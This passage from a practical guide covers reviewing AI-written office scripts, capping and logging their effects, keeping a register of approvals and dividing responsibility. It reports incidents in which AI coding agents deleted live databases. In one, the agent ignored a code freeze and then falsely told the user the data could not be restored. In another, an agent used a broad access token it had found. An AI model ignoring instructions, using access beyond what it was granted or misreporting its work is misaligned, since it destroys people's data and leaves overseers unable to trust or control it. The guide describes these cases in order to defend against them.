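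The reply to Green is that detection rates can be improved. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, a short instruction raised one of them from 3% to 46%. An organisation can design its reviews with such results in mind and then measure whether they work. Green's proposal is similar, since it would require agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. The disagreement is largely about whether organisations will bother to collect that evidence, and Green's pessimism about this seems fair. The company in the study by He and colleagues set a public target for the number of merged changes, which didn't reflect that reviews were becoming less thorough.

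Bodkin and colleagues propose audits to test whether people at AI companies understand the work they approve. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it. Nobody has tried this yet, and the full procedure would be far too much work for an office script. But before accepting the approval, a manager could borrow the idea by asking the analyst one question that anyone who has read the script properly can answer, such as "Which overdue customers won't get a reminder, and why?"

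### What might make reviews better

Telling reviewers what to look for is the best-supported measure, and it takes almost no effort. The clerk could add a line to the handover note: "Please check who could get a reminder by mistake, and whether anyone else could use the mailbox." A reviewer who is looking for security problems could overlook other faults, but Braz and colleagues couldn't measure this because they had removed other problems from their code. Reading a short script twice, once for security and once for the business rules, is a quick precaution.

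The evidence for checklists is weaker. Neither checklist in that experiment clearly improved on the plain instruction, though groups of about 40 people are too small to rule out a modest benefit. Braz and colleagues summarise earlier results, which are mixed. In one experiment, students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, but several others showed no difference. A checklist may be more useful to the clerk, who might not otherwise think of asking about security.

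A second reviewer helps most when both reviewers work separately and then compare lists. In Panko's study, pooling the group members' findings raised the detection rate by 20 percentage points, and the meeting itself added nothing.

Smaller pieces are easier to review, if the Cisco results are right. The requester can ask the chatbot to build a 2,000-line program in ten parts that each do something testable. Reading the code still takes 5 to 10 hours in total, but the reviewer can spread it over several sessions and reject a bad design after the first 200 lines. Somebody has to test the whole program once it is assembled, because working parts can still fail when combined.

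In about 15% of the reviews in the Cisco study, the code's authors had added notes for the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. This could mean that the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or that the notes had made the reviewers less careful. The researchers read 300 of these reviews and concluded that the first explanation was right. That explanation doesn't apply when a chatbot writes the notes, because no person has gone back over the work, and the notes can still make the reviewer less careful.

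Someone with four hours a week for reviews can read 800 to 1,600 lines. Once requests exceed that, the organisation has to find more reviewers, make people wait or let some code through unread. He and his colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go without human review, rather than leaving the choice to a tired reviewer. They haven't tested whether limiting reviewers' load affects the number of faults.

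Yu and colleagues suggest sharing AI-written changes among more reviewers so that nobody sees too many of them, but this is also untested. A new reviewer may be more alert but knows less about the code. Yu and colleagues also suggest having a second person look again after a long run of approvals. A run by itself is weak evidence that the reviewer has become careless. If 80% of scripts deserve approval, a perfectly careful reviewer will still approve ten in a row about 11% of the time.

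An organisation could test whether any of these remedies works for it by planting faults and counting how many its reviewers find. Researchers have long planted faults in experiments like Panko's, but there is little evidence that doing so keeps reviewers alert in everyday work. Reviewers should know that the organisation does this, and someone must keep a list of the planted faults and remove every one before the code goes into use. Measuring a reviewer's detection rate precisely also takes time, because it requires many planted faults. A reviewer who finds 10 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

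The clerk could already run a small trial with the chatbot's first script. It contains five known faults, and with a made-up password and made-up customers it is safe to share. Anyone who offers to review scripts for the firm could spend half an hour on it, with the request and the four lines of data but no hints, and then compare the faults they find with the analyst's list.

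## Limiting the damage from faults that pass review

If the analyst missed a fault in the invoice script, the fault will reach customers once the script is approved. The firm can still limit the harm by placing restrictions on what the script can do that work even if its code is wrong.

### Limits on the invoice script

The chatbot's first version is a useful test. Suppose a careless reviewer had approved it with all five faults, and the clerk had run it on 1 December:

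| Measure | In the invoice script | What it would have contained |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal access | A login that can send from the credit control mailbox but can't read it | Anyone who found the password could have sent emails, but not read customers' replies |
| Trial mode | The script saves drafts, and the clerk sends them | All three reminders, which were all wrong |
| Cap | No more than 20 reminders a run | Nothing that day, but a mass mailing if the file had been longer |
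| Staged release | Five customers in the first week, everyone later | Widespread faults, such as the wrong date order |
| Log | One line for every invoice in the file, whether or not it got a reminder | The disappearance of invoice 7690, once somebody read the log |
| Copies | The input files from each run | No fault, but the analyst could have reproduced the run |
| Stop and undo | Messages wait 30 minutes before they leave, and IT can switch off the script's login | The three wrong reminders, if somebody noticed in time |

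Saving the script's reminders as drafts helps most, but only while the clerk reads them, and the clerk may stop after months of correct drafts. The clerk also can't discover from the drafts that the script never wrote a particular reminder.

The cap takes three lines of code, placed just before the script connects to the mail server:

```python
LIMIT = 20
if len(overdue) > LIMIT:
    raise SystemExit(f"{len(overdue)} reminders found, limit {LIMIT}. Nothing sent.")
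```

It stops the whole run, because a script that sent 20 of 90 reminders would leave the clerk to work out who had received one. A limit of 20 suits a firm that normally sends about 12. It applies to each run, so the number of wrong reminders can still reach

cap × runs before somebody notices

If the script runs weekly and the first complaint comes after three runs, the total is 60. Reading the log every Monday could therefore reduce the harm as much as setting a far lower cap. The chatbot might also drop these three lines the next time it rewrites the script. If the mail administrator sets a similar limit on the script's login, changing the script can't remove it.

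Staged release is likely to miss rare faults. If a fault affects one customer in 50, a trial with five customers has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). The confusion between the two Delta Prints is one such fault.

The log also solves the problem of a connection that breaks halfway through a run, which the analyst left open. If the script logs each reminder as it goes out and skips any invoice already logged that day, a second run sends only the remaining reminders.

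### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs a community and events for software entrepreneurs. According to SaaStr, he had spent nine days and more than 100 hours vibe coding when the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

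Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr says that Lemkin gave eleven warnings about the freeze in capital letters, but in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the eleven warnings appear to concern a database that the agent had filled with 4,000 fictional people. In both accounts, the agent had clear instructions but was still technically able to violate them.

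The test version and the live app shared one database, which SaaStr admits it had never imagined. If the two had used separate databases and the agent had been able to reach only the test one, the same command would have destroyed only test records.

The agent then wrote that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

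Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). The company began separating test and live databases automatically, improved its restore function and announced a mode that lets users plan with the agent without changing anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads only a copy of it. But when a user publishes a new version of an app, changes to the structure of the test database, such as a deleted column, carry over to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial on a temporary copy and waits for the user's approval. That is much safer, though a user who doesn't program may not understand what they are approving.

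Separation also fails if an agent can find a password or token for the live system. In April 2026, an agent working for the start-up PocketOS deleted its live database while trying to fix something unrelated. Railway, the company that hosted the data, describes the incident in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the user's Railway account, although Railway also offered tokens with more limited access. Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a database, but the agent used another route that deleted it immediately.

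TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* relays the founder's complaint that the backups sat on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command deleted both. Railway later recovered the data, and it has extended the 48-hour delay to every route and to the backups. A firm that relies on backups should keep at least one that the script's login can't reach, and practise restoring from it.

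### What the UK government advises

The UK Government's *AI Insights* guidance on coding assistants, updated in December 2025, relies on technical limits of this kind. It is for government developers, though it invites private organisations to use it too. Three of its measures bear directly on these incidents:

- **Protected main branches.** The official copy of the code accepts no change until another person has reviewed it.
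- **Separate production secrets.** Passwords for live systems stay out of the place where people write code, because an assistant may send whatever is open there to the company that provides it.
- **Multi-stage deployment.** Each change passes through test systems before it reaches the live one.

The guidance warns that a coding assistant may bring unacceptable risk where people develop, maintain and run a service in a single environment. The clerk's folder was such an environment, since it held the script, the customer list and the mailbox password. An office can imitate the three measures without a software team's tools. The analyst keeps the approved script in a folder where the clerk can run it but not edit it, the clerk types the password at each run, and every new version first runs in a test folder with made-up addresses.

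### When approval expires

The analyst approved one file for one job on one kind of data. That approval should lapse when any of these things happens:

- Somebody edits or regenerates the code.
- The input changes. A new date format would make the corrected script stop, which is safe. But suppose the accounts team renumbers the customers, and the customer file shows the new numbers while the invoice export keeps the old ones. The script could then email the wrong firms without an error.
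- The script gains users or access. A second branch may give its customers 60 days to pay, and a login that can also change the accounts makes every remaining fault more dangerous.
- The owner leaves, and nobody is left who knows what the script should do.

After a small edit, the analyst only needs to compare the two files, read the changed lines and rerun the tests. A regenerated script needs a full review, even if the clerk used the original prompt.

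The same prompt can produce different code because a language model usually chooses each piece of its answer with some randomness, and the company may have replaced the model since the last request. The clerk didn't specify how to match invoices to customers, so one version might use the account number and the next the customer's name, and both would run.

In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), seven runs of one prompt with Claude Opus 4.6 produced programs of about 790 to 1,320 lines, in 10 to 17 files. With Opus 4.7, the code that controls a page's appearance varied much less, but scores for how well the programs worked still ranged from 39 to 42. When Surikov ran each of the 26 Python requests ten times, a request got the same security verdict in about four runs out of five, and on average only about eight of the 26 got the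 same verdict in all ten runs. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that data analyses also differed between runs with identical settings.

A model's overall fault rate may vary less than the individual programs it writes. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, asked three openly available models for three C++ solutions to each of 851 tasks. For a given model, the share of programs with a confirmed memory or arithmetic fault varied by no more than 1.8 percentage points between rounds. If office scripts behave similarly, regenerating a reviewed script loses the benefit of the review. With the earlier invented figures, the review lowers the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 5.3%, and regenerating the script returns it to 10%.

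Better specifications may weaken this argument. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) reports generating ten programs from a fixed specification for each of two tasks, pricing and authorisation, and all 20 passed their checks. The paper doesn't treat this as proof that the programs were equivalent, and a process that fails one time in ten would still pass ten times in a row about 35% of the time. The clerk also has only a three-sentence prompt, not a specification with its own checks. The clerk is safer keeping the approved file and treating the prompt as a record of what they wanted.

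### A register of scripts

Approval can expire unnoticed if nobody has written down what it covered. Six fields are enough:

| Field | Entry for the invoice script |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Emails a reminder for each invoice with a balance more than 30 days past its due date |
| Owner | The credit manager; only the clerk runs it |
| Reviewer | The warehouse analyst, who approved it with conditions on 4 December 2026 |
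| Version | reminders.py, version 2, with its fingerprint |
| Access | Reads the invoice export and customer file; sends from the credit control mailbox, up to 20 messages a run |
| Review date | 4 June 2027, or earlier if the code, input, users, access or owner changes |

The fingerprint is a long code that Windows calculates from the file with the command `Get-FileHash reminders.py`. Changing a single character of the script changes the fingerprint, so the clerk can check that the file is still the approved one. The accounts team should look in the register before it renumbers customers, and the review date is meant to catch changes that nobody thought to report. Scripts that need only a self-check can be left out, because people will stop filling in the register if they have to list those too.

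Banks have faced a similar problem with spreadsheets that staff build for themselves. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on a set of trades in 2012, and its own inquiry found faults in a new model for measuring the trades' risk. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result. The error made the trades look less risky, though it wasn't the main cause of the loss. The bank's reviewers had approved the model despite noting that the manual process was prone to error.

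Many banks now keep an inventory of their important spreadsheets, with an owner, a risk rating, editing restrictions and a date for the next check. In guidance issued in 2011, US regulators asked banks to record similar details for their models, including who was responsible, any limits on use and how long each one should remain valid. A bank can use its inventory to find out which spreadsheets to check again and whom to ask about them, though an inventory wouldn't have corrected JPMorgan's formula.

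### Who answers for a failure

Customers can normally hold the organisation responsible. In English law, for instance, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work. Inside the firm, the sensible rule is that people answer for what they controlled:

| Who | Answers for |
|---|---|
| Requester | Describing the job honestly, reporting known problems and keeping to the conditions of approval |
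| Reviewer | Finding what a competent person could have found in the time available, and refusing work outside their knowledge |
| Manager | Deciding to use the script, and giving the reviewer enough time and the freedom to say no |
| Organisation | The logins, limits, backups and register that decide how far a mistake can spread |

Suppose the renumbering happens, and 15 customers receive details of other firms' debts. The clerk followed every condition, and the analyst had tested the script on data whose numbers matched. If the firm had no register, the accounts team couldn't have known that the script depended on the old numbers. Most of the responsibility then belongs to the organisation, but the clerk will get the first angry phone call, and people will then ask who approved the script.

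*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that there is a pattern in which the person nearest an automated system may take the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because an indirect reading of a crucial water level misled them. The control room had no direct indicator of that level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began. The headlines blamed human error, which Elish notes usually means the operator's error and not the designer's.

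Elish doesn't claim that operators are blameless or that they always take the blame. In one exception, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. Investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public. Elish's argument rests on a few famous accidents and concerns public blame more than legal liability, so it can't show how often the wrong person takes the blame in an office.

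In December 2025, an outage hit a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs. Amazon attributes it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The Decoder relays a Financial Times report that the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, who didn't need a second person's approval. Both accounts can be true, but Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that the missing safeguard mattered at least as much as the user's mistake.

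The UK guidance tells programmers to take "sole responsibility" for changes they make with an AI assistant, and to accept only code they understand. That is reasonable for a developer who can read the code and reject it. The same rule would put the clerk in a "moral crumple zone", where they would be blamed for faults they had little power to prevent.

Responsibility therefore has to be divided fairly before anything goes wrong. The clerk needs permission to stop the script without asking anyone. The manager should record in the register the decision to use the script and any limits on the review, such as the analyst getting 20 minutes after asking for two hours.
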